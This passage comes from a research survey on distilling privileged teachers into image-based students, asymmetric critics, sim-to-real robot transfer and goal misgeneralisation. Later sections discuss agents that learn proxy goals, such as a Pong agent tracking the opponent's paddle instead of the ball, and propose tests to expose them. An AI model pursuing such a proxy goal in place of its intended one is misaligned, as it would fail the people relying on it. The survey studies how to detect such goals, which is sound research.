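The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains only on situations from the teacher's runs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that errors then build up because one mistake can take the student somewhere the teacher never went, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make another. A student that errs in a fraction ε of the teacher's situations can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes, on average, in an episode of *T* steps. In a 100-step episode, an error rate of 0.1% could therefore lead to an average of ten mistakes, compared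 with 0.1 if errors did not build up.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples from the places the student actually reaches:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the student trains on the recorded observations and actions.
2. The student acts, which takes it into new situations, including ones that follow from its mistakes.
3. The teacher labels each of these situations with the action it would take there.
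4. The trainer adds the new examples to the earlier ones and retrains the student on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the trainer keeps the version that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, some version of the student satisfies

*J*(student) ≤ *J*(teacher) + *uT*ε + a constant

where *J* is the total cost of an episode and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to it if the teacher takes over afterwards. Here ε is the error that the best available student still makes on the collected examples. The guarantee is relative to the teacher, so it gives no protection against a teacher that does the wrong thing. It also gives little protection if the student's observations omit the facts behind the teacher's choices, because then ε can't be small.

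### Privileged critics and state estimators

An asymmetric actor-critic needs no teacher. The actor, which is the policy, learns from reward with the help of a privileged critic. In the version that Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, analyse, the critic learns

*Q*(*s*, *z*, *a*) = E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … | *s*, *z*, *a* ]

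where *z* is the actor's memory of its observations, such as the last few frames. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that the critic rates above average. The actor receives only *z*, so the trainer can discard the critic, and the state with it, when training ends.

A state estimator is a network *g* that learns to recover the state from the same memory, for instance by minimizing ‖*g*(*z*) − *s*‖². The agent that followed a bot through coloured spheres trained partly in this way, by predicting the bot's relative position. Chen, Mukadam and colleagues (2026), in *PTLD*, use a common variant in which the target is a learned summary of the state:

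‖*E*(*o*) − *Ê*(*s*)‖

The encoder *Ê* produces this summary from privileged state, and the encoder *E* learns to produce the same summary from the robot's sensors. How well *E* can do this depends on what information the sensors provide. When Chen and colleagues estimated the orientation of an object in a robot hand, the average error was 0.43 radians (about 25 degrees) using the hand's joint readings and 0.21 radians after they added touch.

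Trainers often combine these methods. On a simulated task where the hand had to keep turning an object, Chen and colleagues compared students that matched a finished teacher's summary with agents that learned from reward, using a privileged critic and a similar matching target. With joint readings alone, the two scored almost the same, 139.0 and 141.9. When the agents also received the object's pose, the reward-trained agent scored 168.6, compared with 153.1 for the student and 159.4 for the teacher. An agent that learns from reward can therefore outperform the teacher a student would copy.

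### Two doors and a sign

Suppose an agent stands between two doors. A prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either door, and opening the wrong one ends the episode with nothing. A sign around the corner shows which door to open, and the round trip to read it takes ten steps. The teacher gets the prize's position from the simulator, so it walks straight to the correct door.

At the start, the student's image is the same wherever the prize is. Half of the teacher's examples go left and half go right, so the student minimizes cross-entropy by giving each direction a probability of 50%, and it finds the prize half the time. If it outputs a steering angle and training penalizes squared error, it does even worse, because the error is lowest at the average of left and right, which leads into the wall between the doors.

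DAgger doesn't fix this. If the student happened to wander around the corner, the teacher's labels there would match the sign, and the student could learn to follow the sign once it was in view. But no label would teach the student to go to the sign, because the teacher never needs to read it. Copying would have worked if the sign had hung above the starting point, where the student could have used it to predict the teacher's choice.

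Training on reward favours reading the sign first. Ignoring the walk to the door, which is the same either way, guessing earns 0.5 on average. Reading the sign makes the prize certain but delays it by ten steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it earns 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The detour would be worth taking even if it were 68 steps long. But the agent has to discover it by trial and error, which may take a long time.

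A critic that is given the prize's location affects the actor differently from a teacher that is given it. When the prize is on the left, the critic rates going left at 1 and going right at 0, and when it is on the right, these ratings swap. The actor can't distinguish the two cases, so each direction averages 0.5. Once the actor has learned to follow the sign, the critic rates the detour at about 0.90 in both cases, and the actor learns to take it.

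This only works if the critic also receives the actor's memory. An agent back at the start can expect nearly the full prize if it has read the sign, and half if it hasn't. The state is the same in both cases, so a critic given only the state would assign them the same value, and reading the sign would seem to achieve nothing. Lambrechts and colleagues note that earlier work had proved this kind of critic to be biased, and that the remedy was to condition it on both the state and the history.

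With a state estimator, the outcome depends on how the agent uses the estimate. At the start, an estimator trained on squared error will place the prize halfway between the doors. A policy trained on reward can still learn to visit the sign. But if the trainer feeds the estimate into the teacher's old policy, the agent has the same problem as the copying student, because that policy never learned to look for a sign.

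### How large the imitation gap can be

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy a student learns by copying it the imitation gap. They prove that a perfectly trained student averages the teacher's behaviour over all the states that look the same to it:

π_S(*a* | *o*) = E[ π_T(*a* | *s*) | *s* looks like *o* ]

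One of their examples is a corridor with a goal at one end and an agent in the middle that can see only a short distance. A sensible agent would walk to one end and turn back if the goal wasn't there. The student that copies its teacher instead steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. If each end is ten squares away and the agent sees one square ahead, walking straight brings an end into view after nine steps, while the random walk takes 81 on average.

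In a two-dimensional version of this task, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the student could see, training 25 students for each combination. Students were nearly optimal when both had the same range. Letting the teacher see even slightly farther than the student made the students much slower, although the largest gap didn't always produce the slowest students.

Copying can also be worse than doing nothing. In the Poisoned Doors task, the first door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code that the agent must discover. One of the other doors gives 2 and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2, but the student doesn't, so it copies the teacher by opening one of the uncoded doors at random. With four doors, its average reward is −2/3. In the experiments, the best copying method scored −0.59. Plain reinforcement learning scored 0, presumably because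 it learned to avoid the bad doors but never found the code.

Their method, ADVISOR, scored 1, the best possible result for an agent that doesn't know which door gives a reward of 2. It trains an extra copy of the student purely by imitation and measures how far that copy's action probabilities are from the teacher's. The imitation loss gets the weight *e*^(−α*d*), where *d* is this distance and α is a setting, and the reward-based loss gets the remaining weight. In the two-door example, this would train the student on reward at the start, where the teacher's choice is unpredictable, and on the teacher's actions after the sign comes into view.

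ADVISOR also helped with realistic images. When agents had to reach a given point inside a simulated building, those trained with ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. When agents had to find a type of object, those trained with ADVISOR took more efficient routes but succeeded slightly less often than those trained with reinforcement learning (29.9% against 31.6%).

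### Teachers that take the student's limits into account

Another remedy is to change the teacher. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train both policies together and subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward wherever the student can't match its actions. The teacher maximizes

E[ *r*(*s*, *a*) − *D*_KL(π_T, π_S) ]

where *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of action probabilities. Drawing the student's images at every step would be slow, so a third network predicts the student's actions from the teacher's input.

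In the two-door example, a teacher that heads straight for the prize differs by ln 2, or about 0.69, from a student that picks either direction with equal probability. Reading the sign first lowers the teacher's reward by only about 0.10. If the student can learn to obey the sign, the teacher therefore does better by visiting it, even though it already knows where the prize is, and the student can then copy this useful detour.

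Messikommer and colleagues tested a similar case with a maze in which the student can't tell safe squares from lava. An ordinary teacher took the short path through the maze, and its students failed. A teacher trained with the penalty walked around the maze, and its student reached the target in every test run.

They also trained drones to fly between pillars. The teachers received the distance to each pillar, so they had no reason to point the camera where they were flying. They succeeded more than 98% of the time, but students trained by behaviour cloning and DAgger succeeded only 5% and 8% of the time. The full method raised this to 46%, and its teacher learned to face the direction of flight. Most of the improvement did not depend on the penalty, since a version without it reached 38%, probably because the student shared its final layers with the teacher and so benefited from the teacher's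 much larger experience. The penalty and the related changes to the teacher mattered more on a drawer-opening task, where they raised success from 61% to 88% in the paper's table of results, although its text gives the final figure as 77%.

### When extra input makes copying worse

The imitation gap arises because the student has too little information, but extra information can also make a student do worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, but when it drives, it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the brakes are applied. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to learn from the road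 instead, and it drives well.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect with exact state and with images. They added the expert's previous action to the input, which helps predict the next action because experts often repeat actions. They added it as an extra number in the state for MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and for Hopper, a one-legged robot. For the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, they drew it on the screen as a small symbol. Each comparison used the same network design and demonstrations with and without the previous action.

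All the policies predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings almost perfectly. When they controlled the game or robot themselves, the policies with the extra clue needed many more demonstrations to match those without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra clue improved predictions on the recordings but lowered the score in play. The problem occurred whether the policies saw exact state or pixels.

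*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the clue in these experiments was artificial. It can also occur naturally when a policy receives several past frames, because the frames reveal what the agent has just been doing. De Haan and colleagues cite earlier driving experiments in which adding the car's past positions improved predictions on recordings but cut the distance driven from 269 to 145 and raised collisions from 3.4 to 6.5. Stacking frames to show motion can therefore make an agent that learns by copying perform worse.

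This is usually a capability failure, since a car that doesn't brake is not skilfully pursuing another goal. But it resembles learning a proxy goal, because two rules fit the training data and the network learns the one that later stops working.

De Haan and colleagues' solution is to train one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets in the environment to find which inputs to switch off. In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the misleading clue within tens of episodes. The method depends on the encoding, because the clue needs its own input. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar inputs by a fixed rotation, which preserves all the information, the reward fell from −137 to −145, or from −140 to −165 when they used expert labels to choose the subset. For the Atari games, they first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers that described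 separate features of the scene.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites work that attributes them to a feedback-driven shift in the situations a policy meets, rather than to confusion about causes. The paper describes the problem as unsolved either way. Each known case has needed either its own fix or the general but burdensome remedy of asking the expert for more labels, as in DAgger.

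### When copying beats learning from reward

A privileged teacher is still often the better choice. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which each observation identifies the state with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small, and may be misleading otherwise. The student receives the last *L* observations.

If the world is deterministic, each new observation adds to what the student already knows, and its uncertainty soon becomes small. In an episode of *H* steps with *S* possible states at each step, the loss from copying an optimal teacher is at most of the order of

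δ + *H*√*S* (8δ)^(*L*/2)

When δ is small, adding frames quickly shrinks the second term. If the world is random enough, extra frames don't help because older frames contain no information about the present. In that case, a student with a 1% chance of misreading each state will misread about one state per 100-step episode, however many frames it remembers. An agent trained on reward can compensate by choosing an action that is acceptable in all the states it might be in, instead of reproducing an action meant for one of them.

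Experiments with simulated walking robots fit this pattern. Without randomness, DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and took less time than reinforcement learning. When Song and colleagues added random noise to the motors of a humanoid and a dog, reinforcement learning did better than DAgger at the higher noise levels. Longer memories sometimes helped reinforcement learning but didn't help DAgger.

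They also found that the best teacher for a task isn't always the one trained on it. When the motor noise in the student's world was fixed, teachers trained with more noise than that produced better students, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. Such teachers tend to act similarly in similar states, so it does less harm if the student confuses two of them. The two-door problem remains, because the theory assumes that observations are already informative, and the agent can't see the sign until it goes to look.

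Lambrechts and colleagues analyse the benefit of a privileged critic, which receives the state as well as the actor's memory. A critic that receives only the memory has to give one value to different situations that look alike, which they call aliasing. Aliasing adds a term to the bound on the critic's error, and this term grows with the difference between what the full history and the memory imply about the state. The term disappears for a privileged critic, so its advantage should be greatest when the actor remembers little.

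With a privileged critic, the actor has to learn from ratings that depend on facts it can't see, which may increase another error term. The proof covers only linear models with a fixed form of memory, so it explains why a privileged critic can speed up learning but doesn't guarantee that it will. In theory, the best policy the actor could learn is the same with either critic.

### Whether a student copies a wrong goal

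These studies measure how well a student performs its teacher's task. None of them tests whether a teacher that competently pursues a proxy goal passes that goal on to an image-based student, so the answer has to be inferred from how the methods work.

The mouse that learned to go to the corner from an exact grid could serve as a teacher. Suppose its student receives a full picture of the maze, so that there is no imitation gap. The labels would then fit the following goals:

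| The teacher goes to | Cheese in the distillation levels | Goals that fit the labels |
|---|---|---|
| The corner | Anywhere | The corner |
| The corner | Always in the corner | The corner or the cheese |
| The cheese | Anywhere | The cheese |
| The cheese | Always in the corner | The corner or the cheese |

When the cheese can be anywhere, a student that copies well should inherit its teacher's goal, whether right or wrong. DAgger would strengthen a wrong goal by adding more labels that lead to the corner. The student's training doesn't use the true reward, which would favour the cheese in these levels.

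When the cheese is always in the corner during training, the student's own biases influence which goal it learns. It could learn to go to the corner from a teacher that goes to the cheese, or the reverse. The student therefore needs to be tested separately from the teacher, on levels where the cheese is somewhere else.

ADVISOR would probably not detect a wrong goal. Weihs and colleagues tested it with a faulty teacher that gave random advice near the goal, and in a task with lava, ADVISOR scored 0.94 while pure imitation scored 0.02. But ADVISOR gives random advice little weight because it is unpredictable. A teacher that always walks to the corner is easy to predict, so the student would copy it almost completely. Student-informed training has a similar limit, since it does not penalize a consistent wrong goal that the student can easily match.

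What a student inherits also depends on what it copies from its teacher. In *All-For-One*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a student to match its teacher's internal features but learn its actions from expert demonstrations. The student did better than its teacher, partly because it avoided errors in the depth maps and object outlines that the teacher received from large vision models. The student could inherit a wrong goal from such a teacher only through the features, which seems less likely than inheriting one by copying actions.

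A privileged critic supplies no actions to copy, but even accurate value estimates can't make up for a lack of training levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. A state estimator might have more influence on which goal the agent learns. Training the network to predict the cheese's position could favour the right goal, while training it to predict the mouse's distance from the corner could favour the wrong one.

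Researchers could test these predictions in the maze with little compute by training one teacher for each goal and many image-based students for each row of the table. The two rows in which the cheese is always in the corner would be especially informative because both teachers make nearly the same moves there. Their students should therefore have similar goals, unless small differences in the teachers' action probabilities are enough to pass on a goal.

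## Which policies transfer better from simulation to real robots?

In the most closely matched comparison, policies that learned from reward worked better on a real robot than policies that copied a state-based teacher, although both acted on the same camera images. Both methods used privileged state during training, either in the critic or in the teacher, so the experiment doesn't show whether state or pixels transfer better.

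Sim-to-real transfer means running a physical robot with a policy trained in simulation. A state-based policy can run on the robot only if sensors or software estimate the state variables it was trained on.

### Feeding camera estimates to a state-based policy

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn a block to one target orientation after another with a five-fingered robot hand. The policy received the positions of the fingertips and the block, and the rotation still needed, but no images. On the real hand, a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. The block's pose came either from the same system or from a separate neural network that received images from three ordinary cameras.

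The researchers counted how many targets in a row the hand reached before it dropped the block, ran out of time or got to 50. Over ten trials each, the median was 13 with motion capture and 11.5 with cameras. Individual trials ranged from 1 to 50, so ten per method are too few to show which was better.

In simulation, the same policy had a median of 50 when given exact poses. Motion capture locates a marker to within a fraction of a millimetre, so errors in the block's position probably explain little of the fall from 50 to 13. Differences in physics are a more likely cause, because the simulator only roughly modelled the hand's tendons and soft contacts.

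Training on exact state also made the policy worse on the robot. The camera network was off by about 5 degrees and 9 millimetres on real images, and the policy worked despite these errors because it was trained with noise added to the positions. Without that noise, the median with cameras fell from 11.5 to 3.5. Andrychowicz and colleagues left out the hand's touch sensors because they couldn't simulate the readings realistically.

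A year later, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) kept the same division between a control policy and camera-based state estimators.

### Estimating the state or copying the expert

Neither OpenAI system shows whether a policy that copied the expert directly from images would have done as well. Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026), in *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, compare the two approaches on five simulated tasks. For each task, they train an expert on exact state, freeze it, and record 10,000 episodes of its behaviour. They then train some policies to predict the expert's actions directly from images. They also train an estimator to recover the objects' positions and velocities from the last four camera frames. The frozen expert uses these estimates and the robot's own joint readings to pick the action.

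The table gives success rates in simulation. The last column is for a policy trained to copy the expert's actions using the true state instead of images.

| Task | Expert with true state | Estimator and frozen expert | Best policy copying from images | Policy copying from true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a sphere with a robot arm | 96% | 95% | 50% | 85% |
| Push a cube to a position and angle | 99% | 99% | 6% | 46% |
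| Roll two balls through a maze on a tray | 97% | 93% | 36% | 24% |
| Roll two balls on an open tray | 85% | 64% | 12% | 4% |
| Turn a cube in a robot hand | 83% | 77% | 1% | 0.4% |

Copying did badly even from the true state, so poor vision can't be the whole reason it did badly. An imitation gap can't explain the last column either, because those policies had all the information the expert had.

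Part of the difference is speed of learning. With three times as much training, the policy that copied from the true state rose from 24% to 83% on the tray maze and from 46% to 87% on cube pushing. On the robot hand, no copying policy got above 7% even with the extra training. All the copying policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, whereas most systems that distil a teacher for a real robot use DAgger, which would have been harder to beat.

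Shcherba and colleagues also changed what the estimator learns to get right. Ordinary training penalizes errors in every entry of the state alike, after rescaling. Their added loss compares the action the expert takes on the estimated state with the action it took on the true one. For a small error *e* in the estimate, this loss is roughly

E[ ‖*J* *e*‖² ]

where *J* records how strongly each part of the expert's action responds to each entry of the state. If a sideways error of 1 cm changes the action a hundred times as much as a 1 cm error in height, its penalty is ten thousand times as large. Training begins with the ordinary loss and gradually shifts to the new one. This raised success on the open tray from 29% to 64%, but it didn't help on the robot hand. The new loss alone worked in only one of 15 training runs.

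A frozen expert keeps its goal even if that goal is wrong. If the expert were a mouse that always walked to the corner, regardless of where the cheese was, the cheese's location would not affect its actions, so the new loss would not train the estimator to locate the cheese. Ordinary training would still teach the estimator to do so, but this would not change what the expert did.

On a real robot arm, the estimator and expert pushed a cube to its target in 19 of 25 attempts (76%), compared with 99.2% in simulation. Successful attempts took about three times as many steps as in simulation. Shcherba and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in physics, because the real cube often turned by a different amount than the simulated one. They didn't test any of the copying policies on the real arm, so they showed the advantage of estimating the state only in simulation.

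### Learning from reward or from a teacher

Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, tested two visual policies on a real arm. They trained one directly on reward, a method they call DRIFT, and distilled the other from a state-based teacher through DAgger. Both policies had the same network, received the same wrist-camera images and joint readings, and were trained with the same total compute, counting the compute used to train the teacher.

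Both also relied on an image network that other researchers had trained on natural images. Marangola and colleagues kept this network frozen, which made direct training practical because the policy only had to learn to use the visual features, not to produce them.

The tasks were lifting a cube, pushing a T-shaped block onto a visible target (Push-T), and inserting a square peg into a hole with 2 millimetres of clearance. None of the policies was trained on the real arm.

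| Task | Reward-trained: simulation | Reward-trained: real | Copying: simulation | Copying: real | Real trials per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 82.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 23.3% | 30 |
| Push-T | 99.3% | 76.7% | 93.6% | 30.0% | 30 |
| Cube lifting | 99.7% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% | 20 |

The two methods performed similarly in simulation, but on the real arm they were far apart on every task except cube lifting, the easiest. A gap appeared there too when the object changed. Both policies had trained on a single black cube, and when each made 20 attempts on each of four unfamiliar objects, the reward-trained policy succeeded in 88.8% of attempts and the copying policy in 50.0%. Letting the student's image network keep learning during distillation lowered real-world success to 6.7% on peg insertion and 16.7% on Push-T.

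To find out why, the researchers returned to simulation and tested one kind of change at a time. They made objects heavier or larger, moved starting positions, shifted or narrowed the camera's view, and shoved the gripper or the block. On average across these changes, the reward-trained policies lost about 14% of their original success rate, while the copying policies lost about 42%.

One of these tests comes close to testing the agent's goal. During Push-T training, the target stayed within 1 cm of its usual position in either direction. During peg insertion training, the box with the hole stayed within 5 cm of its usual position. The researchers then placed the targets farther out, on a grid of cells 2 cm wide, and ran 100 episodes in each cell for each of three training runs. The two methods did about equally well within the training range, but the copying policies got worse much faster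 beyond it.

While the target stays within 1 cm of its usual place, "push the block onto the target" and "push the block to the usual place" require almost the same movements. When the target is farther away, they require different movements, as the two goals in the maze do when the cheese is moved. A student that had learned to push the block to the usual place would fail in this way, but so would one that followed the target but pushed less accurately in unfamiliar positions. The block's final position would distinguish the two, because the first student would keep pushing it to the same spot, but Marangola and colleagues report only how often the policies succeeded.

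### Where the privileged state enters

DRIFT's policy acts on images, but its training uses privileged state. The critic receives exact state such as object poses and velocities, and the training code uses the simulator's object outlines to swap in new backgrounds. DRIFT has no teacher whose actions depend on facts the camera may not show, so the experiment is evidence that privileged state does less harm in a critic than in a teacher. The experiment included no policy trained without privileged state, and no state-based policy ran on the real arm.

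It also leaves open why copying did worse. The cause may be an imitation gap, which would fit the small difference in simulation. Or copying may generalize worse than learning from reward even when teacher and student have the same information. Training a new student to copy the finished DRIFT policy from the same images could separate these explanations. If that student also failed on the real arm, the cause couldn't be a teacher's privileged information.

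A result from a different setting supports the second explanation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with training on demonstrations, both starting from a large pretrained robot model. The methods were about equally successful at picking up and placing familiar objects. When the objects or the robot's starting pose were new, performance fell least for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

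Marangola and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each policy network's internal activity in simulation, then measured how unusual its activity was on the real arm. The copying policy's activity was more unusual than the reward-trained policy's. This fits their view that the reward-trained policy is more robust, but the unusual activity could be a result of the failures as much as a cause, because a failing policy gets into strange situations.

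### How firm the result is

The figures amount to 20 successes against 7 on peg insertion and 23 against 9 on Push-T, each out of 30 attempts. Gaps this large would rarely arise by chance between two equally good policies. But these results come from one trained policy per method and task, and retraining with the same method can produce a policy that transfers better or worse.

The way the researchers selected those policies adds some uncertainty. For each method and task, they trained three times, kept the version from each run that did best in simulation, tried each of these five times on the real arm, and ran the full test on the most promising one. They used the same procedure for both methods, so it doesn't plainly favour either, but five attempts are few. A policy that succeeds half the time will succeed in at least four of five attempts about 19% of the time, so the researchers may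 sometimes have chosen a luckier policy over the best of the three.

The choice of image network mattered even more than the choice between reward and copying. Marangola and colleagues used reward to train peg-insertion policies with seven frozen image networks, then tested the best three on the real arm. These three succeeded 82%, 73% and 73% of the time in simulation, but 66.7%, 3.3% and 10.0% of the time on the real arm. The network with the highest real-arm success rate was the smallest of the three. All three received the same information from the camera, but each encoded it differently for the policy and may have discarded different details. If a comparison of reward with copying had used one of the other two networks, success rates on the real arm might have been too low to show much difference.

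### A door-opening robot that first copied a teacher

Copying can still be a good start. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open doors and walk through them using a colour camera and readings from its own body. It succeeded 83% of the time on real doors it had not encountered before. Experts steering the same robot with a virtual-reality headset succeeded 80% of the time and novices 60%, and both groups took longer.

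Xue and colleagues first trained teacher policies that received the exact position of the door and its handle, along with the contact forces on the robot's hands. They then used DAgger to train student policies to imitate the teachers from camera images. In simulation, the teachers succeeded on 80% to 90% of doors, while the students plateaued at 50% to 70%. Further training with reinforcement learning, mostly on a single reward for getting through the door, raised the students' success rate to between 81% and 86%.

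During this last stage, the student learned behaviors its teacher had never shown, such as keeping the handle in view. The teacher didn't need to look at the handle, just as the teacher in the two-door example didn't need to look at the sign. So although the door-opening robot is a success for distillation, copying alone left it performing well below its teacher in simulation.

Variation in appearance mattered at least as much. Policies trained on plain grey doors opened 5% to 20% of simulated doors with new textures. Training with varied solid colours and lighting raised this to 66% to 70%, and training with realistic textures and varied lighting raised it to 81% to 86%.

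Other recent humanoids mix the same ingredients in different proportions. *VIRAL* (2025) trains a camera-based humanoid student purely by copying and runs it on the real robot without further tuning. Its teacher trained on 16 graphics processors and its student, which needs images, on 64. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, train a depth-camera student on both signals at once, minimizing

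λ *L*_reward + (1 − λ) *L*_copying

The weight λ rises during training and stays at 0.9 for the last 20,000 of 28,000 rounds. During those rounds, the student learns mostly from reward and only a little from the teacher.

### Robot soccer with and without exact positions

Researchers have built both state-based and pixel-based soccer players for the same small humanoid robot, which allows a more direct comparison. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes a player trained for one-against-one games that receives the positions of the ball, the opponent and both goals. On the real pitch, 14 motion-capture cameras track the robots and the ball.

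Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced these positions with images from the robot's head camera, shrunk to 40 by 30 pixels. The ball is often out of view, so they gave the policy a memory. They trained the policy on the same reward as the earlier work, with a critic that received the exact positions.

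| Measure | State-based player | Vision-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.51 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Turning speed | 3.17 rad/s | 2.78 rad/s |
| Kicking speed | 2.03 m/s | 1.95 m/s |
| Penalties scored in simulation | 82% | 86% |
| Penalties scored on the real robot | 58% | 40% |

The vision-based player turned more slowly because the turning test put the ball behind the robot, and only the state-based player had the information to start a half-turn immediately. In simulation, the vision-based player was no worse at scoring than the state-based player.

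Vision seems to have reduced scoring on the real robot. The vision-based player scored in 8 of 20 attempts, or 40%. The state-based player's 58% matches the 29 goals in 50 attempts that Haarnoja and colleagues had reported earlier, in a test that allowed ten seconds instead of twelve. With so few attempts, the difference of 18 percentage points could easily be chance. Tirumala and colleagues attribute the vision-based player's larger drop from simulation to changes in lighting and motion blur. The state-based player avoids both problems but needs a pitch with motion capture.

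The vision-based player learned to scan for the ball and follow it with its head without being rewarded for looking around. Tirumala and colleagues also tried to speed up training with recordings of a state-based player, rendered from its head camera's viewpoint. These recordings helped, but noticeably less than recordings of vision-based players, probably because a state-based player never has to look for the ball.

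### Are any of these failures wrong goals?

A low success rate, like a low Atari score, doesn't show whether a policy has the wrong goal or lacks skill, and most robotics papers report little besides success rates.

The failures that researchers do describe mostly look like a lack of skill. Shcherba and colleagues' robot arm failed six cube-pushing attempts, running out of time in four and pushing the cube out of reach in two. OpenAI's robot hand most often failed by dropping the block. An early camera-based soccer player that Haarnoja and colleagues tried on the real robot scored 6 of 10 penalties and hit the post with 3 of the other 4, which suggests that it was aiming at the goal and missing narrowly.

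Haarnoja and colleagues also tested what their state-based player was trying to do by moving the opponent and watching whether the player's behaviour changed. The player did more than chase the ball. When a motionless opponent had the ball, the player first walked into the path between the ball and its own goal in all ten trials. When the opponent stood elsewhere, it went straight for the ball. Its critic also predicted more reward when the ball was rolling towards the opponent's goal, and less when the opponent stood in the way.

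These tests still didn't cover one proxy, because the goals were always at the ends of the same pitch. "Kick towards the goal" and "kick towards that end of the room" required the same kick, just as "go to the coin" and "go right" required the same moves in CoinRun. The state-based player's input doesn't include the room, so it can't use furniture as a landmark, but the vision-based player might learn to aim at a familiar bookcase. Tirumala and colleagues made this less likely by training the vision-based player in four versions of the room, with different lighting and background objects, though they did so to help the policy transfer. Moving a goal along the wall would be a simple way to test whether a player aims at the goal or at its usual location.

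A player that works from images could also use colour as a proxy for the ball. During training, the simulated ball was always a shade of orange, with each colour value within 20% of the original. But the real robot's head followed balls of various colours and sizes, so its policy didn't depend on that exact orange. The tests didn't include a competing object, such as an orange cone beside a blue ball, to show whether the robot would follow the colour or the ball.

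The best candidate for a policy that learned the wrong goal comes from simulated tests of general-purpose robot policies. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), two objects on a table are swapped while the task stays the same. A policy trained by copying demonstrations then fails, and further training on reward doesn't fix this. When a different kind of object replaces the target, success falls to nearly zero with or without that further training. Marangola and colleagues found that training on reward helped with shifts of a few centimetres, but this benefit evidently doesn't extend to every change of layout.

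The paper attributes the failures after a swap to new layouts that are too far from the training data. That could mean that the arm hesitates and misses, which would be a capability failure. It could also mean that the arm reaches smoothly for the place where the target used to be and picks up whatever is there, in which case the policy has learned a location instead of the object its designers intended. A record of which object the gripper touched first would distinguish the two.

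## Is a learned goal easier to read when the inputs are symbolic?

Symbolic input makes a learned goal easier to read if the policy also has a form that people can follow, such as a small decision tree. If the policy is a neural network, researchers have to search inside it for signs of its goal, much as they do with a network trained on pixels.

Reading a policy is useful even when researchers can test it, because a test reveals a wrong goal only if it includes a level where the wrong goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior. A readable policy can suggest which level to build, as happened with the Atari game Pong.

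### The shortcut in Pong

Each player in Pong moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that agents with good scores had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to the ball's height, with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6%. They suggest that the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

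No problem was visible in the scores. Agents trained on the screen image averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 21, and agents trained on object lists averaged 17.2. A human player scores 14.6 and a random player scores −20.7.

Importance maps for the pixel agents show which parts of the screen most affect a network's output. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect for a sensible player. But such a map shows only that an object matters, not how the network uses it. An agent that tracks the ball and aims away from the opponent could produce the same map as one that copies the opponent's height.

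The object-list agent chose its actions with a decision tree over named quantities, so the researchers could trace each decision. In the example they give, the choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. To check this, they made the opponent invisible but left it in play. Both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play.

The tree described only the agent that used it, but it gave the researchers a hypothesis about the pixel agents. The test with the invisible opponent supported that hypothesis without anyone having to read the pixel agents' networks.

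The researchers repaired the object-list agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The retrained agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play against the invisible opponent, winning points with steep shots that were hard to return. If the tree agent in the HackAtari comparison also trained without the opponent in its input, this would explain why a lazy opponent didn't affect it. Painting the opponent's paddle out of the training images might repair a pixel agent, but someone would first have to know that the paddle was the problem.

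The paper treats the shortcut as a misaligned goal, but it could also be a poor method of pursuing the right one. Hiding the opponent doesn't distinguish these explanations. An agent that wants to stay level with the opponent would score badly, and so would one that wants to return the ball but uses the opponent to locate it. A lazy opponent, which stops moving after it returns the ball, would make a better test if researchers recorded where the agent's paddle went. The tree doesn't show which explanation is right either, but its rule was enough to predict the failure.

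### From the screen to a decision tree

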